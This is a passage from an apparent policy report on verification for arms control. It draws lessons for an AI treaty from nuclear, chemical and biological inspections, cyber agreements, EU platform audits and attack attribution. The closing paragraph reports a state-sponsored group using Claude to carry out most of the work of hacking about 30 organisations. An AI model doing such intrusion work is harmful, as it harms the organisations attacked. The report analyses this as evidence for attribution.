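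Iran shows how little these methods can do when a state refuses inspectors access. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities by November. A second war began in February 2026. In June, after a preliminary agreement to end it, the agency's chief expected inspections to resume, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). In September the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, and by late November inspectors had regained access only to the Bushehr power plant, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

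The IAEA last estimated Iran's most sensitive stockpile in June 2025, at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, about ten times the "significant quantity" the agency uses as its measure for one bomb. The agency normally checks nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on its type, but it has not checked this stockpile for 17 months. If inspectors return and find less than they expect, they may not know whether the bombing destroyed the rest or someone moved it. Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025, but Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* reports that the agency does not know exactly where it is.

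Britain, France, Germany and the United States accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and say that no technical reason prevents inspections from resuming (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran replies that it cannot discuss monitoring under threat of further attack. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Whatever the legal merits of Iran's position, other states may share its fear that a list of sensitive sites can also serve as a list of targets.

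The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the strongest formal rights. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects chemical plants under the treaty, and it watched members destroy their declared weapons until they finished in 2023. Any member may also request a challenge inspection of another. According to Wasil and colleagues, the inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification, and the accused state cannot refuse it.

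No member has ever requested such an inspection. An accuser has to name its suspect publicly, may have to reveal intelligence, and will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states do not request inspections of violators backed by a great power. They suggest that in an AI treaty, unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically, so no government has to make the accusation.

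Syria, which had Russia's protection, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up a large stockpile. OPCW staff found gaps and contradictions in its declaration for years afterwards, and chemical attacks continued. Members suspended some of Syria's rights under the convention in 2021. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the chemical programme, several times the number Syria had declared. The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred other states, but no member has ever requested one, so there is no evidence either way.

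### The treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons but provides no means of checking for them. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a leak, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Because outsiders had no right to visit the site, they could not settle the question until the Soviet Union had collapsed. The scale of the programme became clear only when scientists who had worked in it began defecting in 1989.

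In 1991 the convention's members asked a panel of government specialists, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was technically possible. The panel considered 21 measures, ranging from reading scientific journals to leaving instruments permanently inside laboratories. It weighed how well each could distinguish forbidden from legitimate work against its cost and the commercial secrets it might expose. In 1993 the panel gave a cautious yes, concluding that some of the measures would make members more confident in one another's compliance.

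Talks on a binding protocol started two years later. By the spring of 2001 the chairman had produced a 210-page compromise that would create a new organisation to visit declared laboratories and investigate suspicious ones. Members still disagreed about how much the visitors could see and about export controls. That July the Bush administration rejected both the text and the approach behind it, saying it would expose American defence and business secrets without making cheating any harder, and the talks collapsed. In 2022 members set up another working group, with verification on its agenda, and asked it to finish by the end of 2025. The convention still had no standing verification regime in August 2026, when Daley was writing.

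States agreed to inspect chemical plants but not biological facilities, although both hold commercial secrets and can serve civilian or military purposes. One reason is that a chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, which inspectors can check against a plant's records. A biological weapon can begin with a vial, and its makers can grow more or destroy the evidence within days. Another reason is that American chemical companies helped design the inspections they would face, while drug companies fought the protocol for biological inspections. AI developers could likewise help design inspections or oppose them.

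### Three inspections or seven

When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests, they disagreed about how many times a year each could inspect the other. Seismologists could detect underground explosions from abroad but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, and only an on-site inspection could settle the doubtful cases. The United States had once wanted 20 inspections a year but had reduced its demand to seven by early 1963. Khrushchev offered three. He believed an American negotiator had told the Soviets that about three would be enough, and he felt cheated when the United States asked for more.

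Neither figure, three inspections or seven, came from seismology. Suppose that 100 doubtful tremors occur in a year, that a cheat has hidden ten tests among them, and that inspectors choose tremors at random and always recognise a test site. Three inspections would catch the cheat 27% of the time, and seven would do so 53% of the time. Real inspectors would do better by starting with the most suspicious tremors. In the inspection game, if the loss from being caught is four times the gain from success, a 20% chance of detection deters the cheat, so three inspections would be enough. If the loss is only twice the gain, deterrence takes a 33% chance, and three inspections are too few. Seismologists could estimate the chance of detection, but they had no special knowledge of what a Soviet leader would risk for ten secret tests.

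Drawing on Nancy Gallagher, who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification, Daley argues more broadly that instruments have measurable limits and error rates, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk counts as "adequate" verification, and some of them exploit the uncertainty. During the test-ban debate, scientists showed that a country could in principle muffle an underground explosion. Opponents of a ban assumed that this would be easy and argued that any such possibility ruled out a treaty. Supporters replied that it would be very hard, and disastrous if discovered. Both sides used real science, but it could not settle the dispute.

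The governments avoided the question by signing a treaty in August 1963 that banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could monitor each other without inspections. Underground tests remained legal, and both countries carried out hundreds more. The governments had also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so a compromise of five visits might not have produced a full ban.

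Scientists made more progress when they did not have to decide what counted as adequate monitoring. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with seismologists from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries. They worked out how to share recordings from many national stations and ran three large trials, in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. When diplomats negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, the group had already designed and tested much of the treaty's monitoring system.

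That network now has roughly 300 stations, which detect shock waves in the ground, sea and air and sample the air for radioactive particles. It has detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. The treaty has never come into force, because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. Baker counted eight that had not, and Russia withdrew its ratification later in 2023. Until the treaty is in force, countries cannot use its right to inspect a suspicious site. In February 2026 an American official accused China of testing in secret, and no international body could send inspectors to check.

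Daley thinks AI needs this kind of joint testing, but that it cannot take two decades. The seismologists also had a fairly stable problem, because an explosion of a given size shakes the ground today much as it did in 1976. But a test of ways to recognise a training run may be out of date when the next generation of chips arrives.

### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

The treaties between Washington and Moscow limited missiles and the warheads mounted on them. To verify cuts to warheads in storage, an inspector would also have to confirm that the object in a sealed container is a warhead. Measuring the object's radiation would confirm this, but a full measurement could also reveal how much plutonium the warhead contains and how the plutonium is arranged.

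An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement and shows the inspector only the answer to an agreed question. The two sides might agree to ask whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether there is more than a certain mass of it. A detector sends its readings to a simple computer in a sealed case. The computer compares them with the agreed values, lights a green or red lamp, and erases the data.

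Both sides have to trust the case and the electronics inside it. The host fears a hidden component that stores or transmits the readings, and the inspector fears one that turns the lamp green regardless of what is in the container. Designers therefore keep the electronics simple and build several identical copies. The inspector can choose one copy at random for the measurement and take another home to dismantle, while the host keeps the copy that has been near the warhead.

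Several governments have tested information barriers. At Los Alamos in 2000, American scientists showed Russian visitors a system that checked a classified plutonium component for six properties and displayed only whether it passed. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed similar equipment together between 1996 and 2002 but never put it into service. In a project that began in 2007, Britain and Norway jointly built a barrier and staged mock inspections. In one of these, Norwegians played the nuclear power and a different radioactive source stood in for plutonium. These trials suggested that a country without nuclear weapons could take part without learning how to make one. Convincing both sides that nobody had tampered with the equipment proved harder than taking the measurements, and no treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm a warhead.

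Physicists at Princeton proposed a way to check a warhead without recording its secret design. The host preloads each detector with a count equal to some maximum minus what a genuine warhead would add at that position. Neutrons then pass through the inspected object and add to the count. If the object matches the reference warhead, every detector ends at the maximum, apart from random variation, and the inspector learns only that the two match. In a 2016 laboratory test, the physicists distinguished different arrangements of metal blocks without revealing the reference arrangement. The method still needs one warhead that everyone accepts as genuine.

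A rule on training runs also raises a narrow question, whether a run exceeded the threshold. But an inspector can point a detector at a warhead that stays still and keeps the same composition for years, whereas a training run ends and its chips are then used for other work.

### What 99 compliance mechanisms have in common

Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for patterns in 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties between 1959 and 2015, using a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University. The parties supplied the inspectors themselves in 95% of bilateral cases. Inspectors from an institution appeared in 47.4% of multilateral cases and 4.9% of bilateral ones. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other.

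If every mechanism counts as either bilateral or multilateral, those percentages correspond to 18 of 38 multilateral mechanisms and 3 of 61 bilateral ones. The difference is large, but many entries come from the same few treaties, and most of the bilateral ones reflect the habits of Washington and Moscow. The database records what negotiators wrote into treaties, so it cannot show which kind of inspector detects more violations. The difference does fit the practical point that a hundred states cannot all inspect one another the way two can. On this precedent, the two-state rule on training runs would use national inspectors, and a wider treaty would need an agency.

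The same researchers warn that dual use is "structurally harder" for AI than for chemicals, because the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use while a cluster of GPUs can train medical models or cyberweapons. But this compares a finished weapon with a means of production, and many ingredients of chemical weapons are dual-use too. Makers of pesticides, plastics and ink buy chemicals that a weapons programme could use. Chlorine, which armies have used as a weapon, also purifies drinking water. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by defining a weapon partly by purpose. A toxic chemical is legal if its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds a type and quantity that fit that use. The convention lists chemicals according to their risk and civilian value, and plants that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must declare it.

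A compute threshold works like one of those set amounts, so AI is closer to chemistry than the comparison with sarin suggests. But chips are harder to check than chemicals in other ways. A chemical plant usually needs time and new equipment to change products, and the change may leave residues, whereas an operator can switch a cluster between jobs in minutes without leaving a physical trace. A chemist can also identify a sample of sarin with a standard test, but nobody has an equally reliable test for a dangerous model. Andersson Sundén and colleagues are right that inspectors would have to judge capability as well as presence, but that problem arises after the dual-use problem.

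### What the record leaves out

Baker reviewed the strongest verification system for each type of nuclear agreement: IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, the inspections of the INF and START treaties, and the test-ban sensors. He found no known major failure in any of them, and every known attempt at a serious violation had come to light. But he counts only a few such attempts, and a system that detects half of all violations would still catch three out of three one time in eight. The count is also biased because it leaves out violations that nobody detected.

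Wars, defectors and changes of government sometimes reveal what inspectors missed, as in Iraq, the Soviet biological programme and Syria. These disclosures make the record less one-sided, but they cover few countries and often come many years late. Most have involved weak verification systems, which is mildly encouraging about the strong ones. However, no comparable event has opened the archives of the governments that accepted the strictest inspections and are still in power.

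The treaties are also a selected sample. States signed the ones whose terms they thought they could verify without too great a burden. They left underground tests out of the 1963 test ban and did not adopt inspections for biological weapons in 2001. Successful verification of missile silos and reactors is therefore weaker evidence about AI than it would be if negotiators had chosen their subjects at random.

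Baker is more hopeful, arguing that with enough preparation, such as secure methods for inspecting chips, verifying AI training would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. He points out that each of the strongest verification systems grew out of a weaker one, and recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments can expand later. The nuclear precedent is uncomfortable, because governments agreed to strengthen the IAEA only after Iraq had nearly built a nuclear weapon, and then took six more years to agree on the Additional Protocol.

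Compliance with a treaty also does not prove that verification caused it. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which limited deployed American and Russian warheads, had no verification measures of its own. American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not verify Russian compliance with confidence after inspections under an older treaty lapsed. They expected Russia to comply anyway, because it could hardly afford to keep more warheads.

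## What experience with cyber agreements and platform rules shows

No treaty limits cyber weapons the way New START limited missiles. States have instead made promises about how they will behave on computer networks, and no inspectors check whether they keep those promises. The European Union has gone much further within its own territory, where online platforms must undergo audits and hand over data. Both cases concern software, as does AI once a model has been trained and exists as a file.

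### Why software is hard to inspect

*Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) gives four reasons for the absence of treaties. States cannot measure one another's strength, predict what new techniques will do, detect cheating, or easily punish it. Much of this follows from the nature of software. Attack programs are easy to copy, so a state that deletes one in front of an inspector has not shown that it kept no other copies. Many of these programs also work against only one target, so even an accurate count would be a poor measure of a state's strength.

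Reinhold and Reuter (2024), in *Verification in Cyberspace*, sort traditional verification methods by what they check: where an item is, how many exist, whether a measured property stays below a threshold, and who buys and sells it. Checking where data is reveals little, because its owner can move it abroad in seconds or split it between several countries. Counting doesn't work because data can be copied. Trade controls work badly because armies and companies use the same computers and much of the same software. Software also doesn't leave the kind of physical trace that uranium leaves on a wall.

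Defenders also need attack tools. Security staff use penetration-testing software to break into their own networks and find weak points, so an inspector who found it in a defence ministry would not have found a violation. A program written for a single attack would be stronger evidence. But Reinhold and Reuter note that the great majority of attacks, including those that investigators suspect states ordered, have used off-the-shelf tools.

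Attack programs that depend on a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the maker of the targeted software, can lose their value once an inspector sees them. A missile works as well after an inspection as before, but an inspector who learns of a zero-day can tell the maker, who will fix the flaw, or give it to his own government to use. A RAND study cited by Reinhold and Reuter put the average life of a zero-day at 6.9 years and found that outsiders publicly disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile in a year. A state can therefore expect years of use from zero-days it keeps secret, but could lose them in a day by showing them to inspectors. The information barriers built for warheads would help little, because they test for a property such as weapons-grade plutonium, and attack software has no equivalent.

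Inspection would also be unusually intrusive. People can write malicious software almost anywhere, so Borghard and Lonergan argue that a verifier would need access to all of a government's networks and would learn their weaknesses in the process. This is an extreme form of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

National technical means do not solve the problem either. A satellite can photograph a missile base from orbit, but the cyber equivalent is breaking into the other state's networks. A state that discovers the intrusion cannot tell whether the intruder is checking compliance, spying for other reasons or preparing an attack, and may respond as if it were under attack.

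Other researchers are less pessimistic. *Why the World Needs an International Cyberwar Convention* argues from the history of arms control that all the obstacles to such a treaty can be overcome. Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach* reports that Helene Pleil and her colleagues, who interviewed specialists, suggest restricting how states use cyber tools rather than the tools themselves. That would avoid the need to count software, but the agreement would depend on identifying who carried out an attack.

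Reinhold and Reuter think thresholds are the most promising of the old methods. A verifier could measure a facility's power supply, cooling, network capacity and staff from outside. These indicators are crude but hard to disguise, and they would reveal a large new site. With more access, the verifier could also look for known methods of attack and log which networks the facility contacts, when, and how much data passes. Data centres already record most of this for their own security, so the main addition would be storage that the operator cannot alter.

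Reinhold and Reuter leave open how well this would work. The logs would not directly reveal attacks that use zero-days, and an operator could send its hackers to work on a network outside the agreement. Fixed limits also weaken over time, since ten kilowatts supports more computing every year. The physical measurements work better for monitoring AI training than hacking, because a hacking team can work from a few ordinary computers, while a run of 10^26 FLOP needs tens of thousands of chips.

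Export controls ran into the problem of defining what they cover. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states coordinate their controls on sensitive goods. In 2013 the arrangement added controls on systems for creating and operating "intrusion software", meaning software that evades a computer's monitoring tools or defeats its protections to extract data or change how the computer behaves. The main concern was spyware that companies were selling to repressive governments.

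Security researchers objected because they send one another similar code when they report flaws or respond to attacks. The United States proposed its version of the rule in 2015 and withdrew it after protests. The participating states added exemptions for such work in 2017, and an American rule took effect in 2022. Each government decided for itself throughout which exports to license.

### The pledge of 2015

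On 25 September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property through computer networks for commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover spying for national security. The United States could check compliance through its intelligence agencies and the private security firms that companies hire to find intruders. The pledge is the closest thing to a natural experiment in cyber arms control, because it began on a known date and at least one firm had already been counting intrusions for more than two years.

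FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (June 2016) covers 72 groups that the firm suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Since early 2013, they had broken into 262 networks, 182 of them American. Active intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers had concluded that China appeared to be keeping its word.

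But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit to Washington, in the middle of a decline that was already under way. It offered three explanations:

- Xi was centralising military hacking, and his campaign against corruption discouraged officers from using state resources for their own ends.
- Public reports had exposed Chinese operations, beginning in 2013 with one that traced years of corporate theft to a unit of the Chinese army.
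- The United States had charged five Chinese officers in May 2014 and was threatening sanctions in the weeks before the summit.

FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, thought that all of these had contributed. The timing does not show how much each one mattered. The charges against the officers came weeks before the decline, but Xi had taken personal charge of a new cyber policy group three months earlier. With only one country and one series of counts, we cannot know what would have happened without the pledge.

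The counts may exaggerate the fall. The blog emptywheel pointed out that FireEye's figures could rise later, as companies discovered old intrusions. FireEye's investigators reported that a typical intrusion discovered in 2015 had gone unnoticed for 146 days, so a report published in June 2016 would have missed many that were active in May. This delay cannot explain a decline that began two years earlier. Better concealment might explain part of that decline, since the count drops whether hackers stop or become harder to detect.

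FireEye also counted successful entries into networks rather than what the pledge prohibited, the theft of secrets for commercial gain. It described ten sets of intrusions from the months around and after the pledge. It did not report seeing company secrets leave a network in any of them, although some intruders had collected files and seemed ready to send them. Several had looked for navigation or military technology, which could serve a Chinese company or the Chinese armed forces. FireEye acknowledged that it could not always tell commercial from security espionage without knowing how the thieves used the data. It also doubted that the government directed all 72 groups, since some might be contractors, criminals or patriotic volunteers.

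FireEye had little commercial reason to invent a decline in Chinese hacking, because it earned money from responding to intrusions. In 2016 it cut its annual revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, partly because attacks had become smaller and quicker to clean up, according to IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*.

The American government used this private evidence but did not treat it as conclusive. A senior official quoted in NDTV's *Chinese economic cyber espionage plummets in the US* said the government would use FireEye's report in its monitoring but was not ready to declare China fully compliant.

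Other evidence suggested from the start that Chinese hacking had continued. CrowdStrike, a competitor of FireEye, reported attempts to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the pledge, beginning the day after it. In November 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that Chinese cyber theft had become more frequent and more sophisticated. A month later American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer networks, and said the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. American officials accused China of breaking the pledge, which China denied.

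By then the two countries were in a trade war, and the Trade Representative's findings supported the case for tariffs. Still, the charges were detailed, and several American allies endorsed the accusation. The record fits two readings, though neither is proven. One is that theft really fell for a time, then resumed with different groups using quieter methods. The other is that China acted as the basic inspection game predicts, with compliance depending on the expected penalty, since it made the pledge when American sanctions seemed imminent.

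### Norms without a verifier

The rules that all UN members have accepted for cyberspace are weaker than the pledge. A group of government experts drew up 11 norms in 2015, and the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025) describes them as voluntary and non-binding. Under these norms, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, should help a state whose critical infrastructure is attacked, and should try to stop the spread of malicious tools. They also should not intentionally damage another state's critical infrastructure in breach of international law. An accuser therefore has to show both who carried out an attack and that it was unlawful.

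In principle, other states can judge behaviour against the norms, but no UN body is responsible for doing so. States have a draft checklist of practical steps, which each can apply as it sees fit. They also have a directory of officials to call during an incident, which they practised using in March 2025. A call can prevent a misunderstanding, but it can't verify what the official says. *Confidence Building Measures* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) presents such steps as a way to reassure rivals when arms control isn't achievable.

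In July 2026 these discussions moved to a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. It holds a week of plenary meetings and a week of specialised group meetings each year, with a review conference every fifth year. One group will deal with specific security problems and the other with helping states build their expertise. Both are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026.

The Global Mechanism can keep a record of what states promise, take up new threats without a new mandate, and turn the directory into a working crisis line. But it has no power to inspect a network, investigate an attack or name the state responsible. It also decides everything by consensus, so an accused state could block any finding against itself. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) calls this a de facto veto and says the specialised groups lack the authority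 to settle anything.

Russia called for legally binding agreements at the July session, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Other states think the existing norms are enough and want governments to carry them out. interface's *From launch to delivery* says governments have often been slow to do so. Making the norms binding would not by itself make violations easier to detect. The Biological Weapons Convention is binding, but it did not stop the Soviet programme.

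States have also shut many of the people who could supply evidence out of the Global Mechanism. They blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to attend the plenary meetings, and a single state could block an applicant without giving a reason. EU Cyber Direct notes that many of those excluded run networks or research attacks on them. In 2015 the public evidence about Chinese compliance came largely from people who do this work.

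### A regulator that can demand data

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the risks their services create, for example to elections or children, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also keep a public archive of advertisements and explain their decisions to remove content. The European Commission enforces these rules and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Outsiders can see these companies' data in four ways.

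| Route | Who checks | What the company must provide | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit (Article 37) | A firm that the company hires and pays | Access to relevant data and premises | The auditor starts from the company's own records |
| Public data (Article 40) | Researchers who meet set conditions | Data that users can already see on the platform | The company handles applications and runs the access tools |
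| Internal data (Article 40) | Researchers approved by a national regulator | The data named in the regulator's request | The company can seek changes to protect secrets or security |
| Investigation | The Commission | Documents, explanations, and access to databases and algorithms | Cases take years |

The auditor must be independent. It cannot have sold the company related services in the previous year, and its fee cannot depend on the result. It gives the company a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the company has a month to adopt a report that explains how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it will not. The company must publish this report and the audit within three months of receiving the audit.

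The first audit reports came out in late 2024 and were hard to interpret. One failed duty makes the overall opinion negative, so a company with a minor fault can receive the same verdict as one with many serious faults. Some auditors reached no conclusion on duties the Commission was already investigating, where an independent judgment would have been most useful. It is also unclear how to audit a duty to take "reasonable" steps against a risk to elections. The company gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and an auditor without a better standard may only check whether the company did what it had decided was enough.

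Researchers have found errors in companies' data by comparing it with other sources. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed 353 million records of moderation decisions that the eight largest social media platforms had sent to an EU database in its first 100 days. They compared the records with the platforms' published reports and found many inconsistencies, most of all at X, formerly Twitter. In 2024 Mozilla and CheckFirst, a Finnish research company, tested the advertisement archives of 11 technology companies and found gaps in all of them.

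A 2025 study by Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues checked TikTok's official research tool against data that the company had not selected. Volunteers donated records of the videos they had seen on TikTok, and the researchers requested details of the same videos through the tool. It returned nothing for one video in eight. Random gaps would hardly affect an average, but the missing videos included advertisements and everything from certain accounts, so a researcher who relied on the tool could have reached the wrong conclusion without knowing that anything was missing.

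In an earlier case, academics worked for more than a year with Facebook data that left out about half of the company's American users. Facebook had voluntarily given researchers the data, which covered how its users shared links. In 2021 an Italian researcher noticed that the data did not match a report that Facebook had just published. Facebook said that the omission was a technical mistake. A verifier needs an independent source to discover an omission, whether it is accidental or deliberate.

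Access to internal data is too new to judge, because the detailed rules took effect only on 29 October 2025. The rules require companies to publish an overview of the data they hold, which should help researchers who would otherwise have to guess what to request. But the companies write the overview themselves, and researchers cannot easily request a dataset that it leaves out.

The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million for three violations. X sold its blue tick, which had once marked verified accounts, without meaningfully checking who was behind the accounts that bought it. Its advertisement archive was slow and left out information such as who had paid. X also obstructed researchers entitled to public data, partly through terms of service that barred them from collecting the data themselves.

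The case took almost two years, even though anyone could buy a blue tick or try to use the archive. When the Commission imposed the fine, it had not resolved its questions about illegal content and the manipulation of information on X. Those are harder to judge because they require evidence about how the platform's systems work. In January 2025 the Commission had ordered X to hand over internal documents on its recommendation algorithm and to keep records of future changes.

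Other companies have settled by making binding commitments. In 2024 the Commission accepted TikTok's commitment to withdraw a scheme that rewarded users for watching videos. In June 2025 it accepted commitments from AliExpress on matters including the tracing of its sellers, and in December 2025 it accepted commitments from TikTok on its advertisement archive. In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain public data.

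### What changes when the other side is a state

The Commission and the American officials who monitored the 2015 pledge both relied on samples of evidence that they did not choose themselves. The Commission sees much of a platform through data that the company has extracted and labelled. The officials learned about Chinese hacking partly from firms that could see only their own customers' networks.

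The Commission can demand the missing records, question staff and fine a company up to 1% of its turnover for a false answer. A company that wants to keep its European users has to respond. The United States, by contrast, could not order the Chinese army to produce its logs, and no court had authority that both sides accepted. It could only collect more evidence itself, publish accusations and threaten sanctions.

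The Commission's power over a foreign company also has limits. Senior American officials denounced the fine on X as an attack on American business. Later in December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of promoting censorship. They included a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA and the heads of groups that research online hate and disinformation. A government willing to retaliate over a fine of €120 million would probably object more strongly if foreign inspectors asked for the records of its leading AI laboratories.

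Two states with a rule on training runs could each compel their own developers to keep records and admit auditors, then exchange the results. This would help each government find a company that was hiding a run from it. It would be much less useful if the government had ordered the run, because it would also control the regulator. The other state would have to treat the regulator's report as a declaration and check it against its own evidence.

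## How investigators establish who was responsible for an incident

To decide whom to blame for an attack, a government has to establish which machine or weapon caused the harm, who was operating it, who told them to do so, and which state or company has to answer for it. Each answer may involve a different party. For example, an attack may come from a hospital's hijacked server, controlled by a criminal gang that an intelligence officer has paid.

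Under international law, a state is responsible for what its soldiers and officials do in their official capacity, even when they exceed their orders. It is generally responsible for what private hackers do only if it instructed, directed or controlled them. Investigators who trace an attack to a contractor therefore need evidence of that instruction, direction or control, which they would not need if they had traced it to an army unit.

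### Layers of evidence

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as reducing uncertainty on three levels, rather than as a problem that investigators either solve or don't. On the technical level, specialists examine the malicious code, the servers it contacted and the hours at which the intruders worked. On the operational level, analysts combine these findings with other information, such as what the intruders were looking for, how much skill and money they needed, and which earlier campaigns looked similar. On the strategic level, political leaders test the conclusion, weigh the motives, and decide what to reveal and how to respond. Rid and Buchanan conclude that "attribution is what states make of it", because how much effort a government puts in depends on what is at stake.

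Technical evidence alone can mislead investigators. In February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Parts of it resembled North Korean tools, but researchers at the security firm Kaspersky found that its creators had forged one of the features that pointed to North Korea. American prosecutors later charged Russian military officers with the attack.

### Chemical attacks in Syria

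The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission in Syria, set up in 2014, could establish whether a chemical weapon had been used but not who had used it. At Kafr Zeita, for example, the mission linked a chlorine cylinder to an attack on 1 October 2016 and found reasonable grounds to believe that it had served as a weapon, according to the OPCW (2022). A joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations could name those responsible until Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017. In June 2018, OPCW members voted over Syrian and Russian opposition to let the organisation assign responsibility itself, and it formed an Investigation and Identification Team to do so.

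The team's first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Al-Bab's *New OPCW report blames Assad regime for three chemical attacks in Syria* reproduces its findings. For the attack on 30 March, the team concluded that an Su-22 from Shayrat airbase, operated by the 50th Brigade of the Syrian air force's 22nd Air Division, dropped an M4000 aerial bomb filled with sarin. The team reasoned that such attacks would have needed orders from senior commanders. It could not reconstruct the chain of command, but it could still hold Syria responsible because an air force is part of the state. According to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the report was the first time the OPCW's secretariat had formally charged a member with using chemical weapons.

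The best-known case is Douma, where chlorine killed 43 people on 7 April 2018. In January 2023 the team concluded that at least one helicopter of an elite Syrian unit, the Tiger Forces, had dropped two cylinders on apartment buildings. It drew on 70 environmental and medical samples, 66 witness statements, satellite images, and simulations of how the gas spread and the cylinders fell (Al-Monitor, 2023). In an earlier investigation of an attack in Saraqib, the team similarly checked witness accounts against the terrain and a model of the gas cloud (OPCW, 2021). Witnesses may lie and models may be wrong, but they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way by chance. Agreement is weaker evidence when several analyses depend on the same samples.

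The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", which international commissions of inquiry commonly use. It is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction and has no agreed numerical probability.

Syria denied using chemical weapons and did not recognise the team's authority. It suggested that rebels and rescue workers had staged the Douma attack with bodies brought from elsewhere, or that a bomb had hit a rebel chemical factory. The team investigated these explanations and found no concrete information to support them, according to the Bangkok Post. The team also considered and rejected a former OPCW inspector's argument that someone had probably placed the cylinders by hand. Syria refused the team further access to the site, so it had to rely heavily on evidence others had collected.

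Russia's main legal objection was that only the UN Security Council, where it has a veto, could assign blame, and forensic evidence could not settle that question. In 2024 the team attributed a 2015 mustard gas attack to Islamic State, which made it harder to argue that the team existed only to condemn the Syrian government.

### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread through the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program and then to companies around the world. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not recover the files, which suggested that its makers wanted destruction more than money. The White House later estimated the damage at $10 billion.

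The malware came from a machine owned by the accounting program's maker, which was itself a victim. Security firms linked the code to a group that had attacked Ukraine before. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days, and the British and American governments publicly accused the Russian military on 15 February 2018. Britain's cyber security agency judged Russia "almost certainly" responsible. Neither government published the intelligence behind its accusation. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and described what each had done. Russia has denied involvement and will not hand the officers over, so no criminal court has tested the evidence against them.

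The OPCW team took much longer than the British and American governments but explained its reasoning in public, while the governments asked the public to trust their accusation that Russia was behind the NotPetya malware. That accusation also had consequences outside government. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, which refused to pay, arguing that NotPetya was an act of war. New Jersey courts ruled that the policies' war exclusion did not apply, even if Russia was behind the malware.

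Investigators attribute cyber attacks successfully more often than the difficulty of the task suggests. Egloff's *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* calls attribution "a tedious process" but argues that states have become better at it and that investigators have identified the source of much significant cyber activity. This argument covers only operations that someone noticed.

### When the developer holds the evidence

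In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that a group it labelled GTG-1002 had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, while people made four to six important decisions in each campaign. It said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

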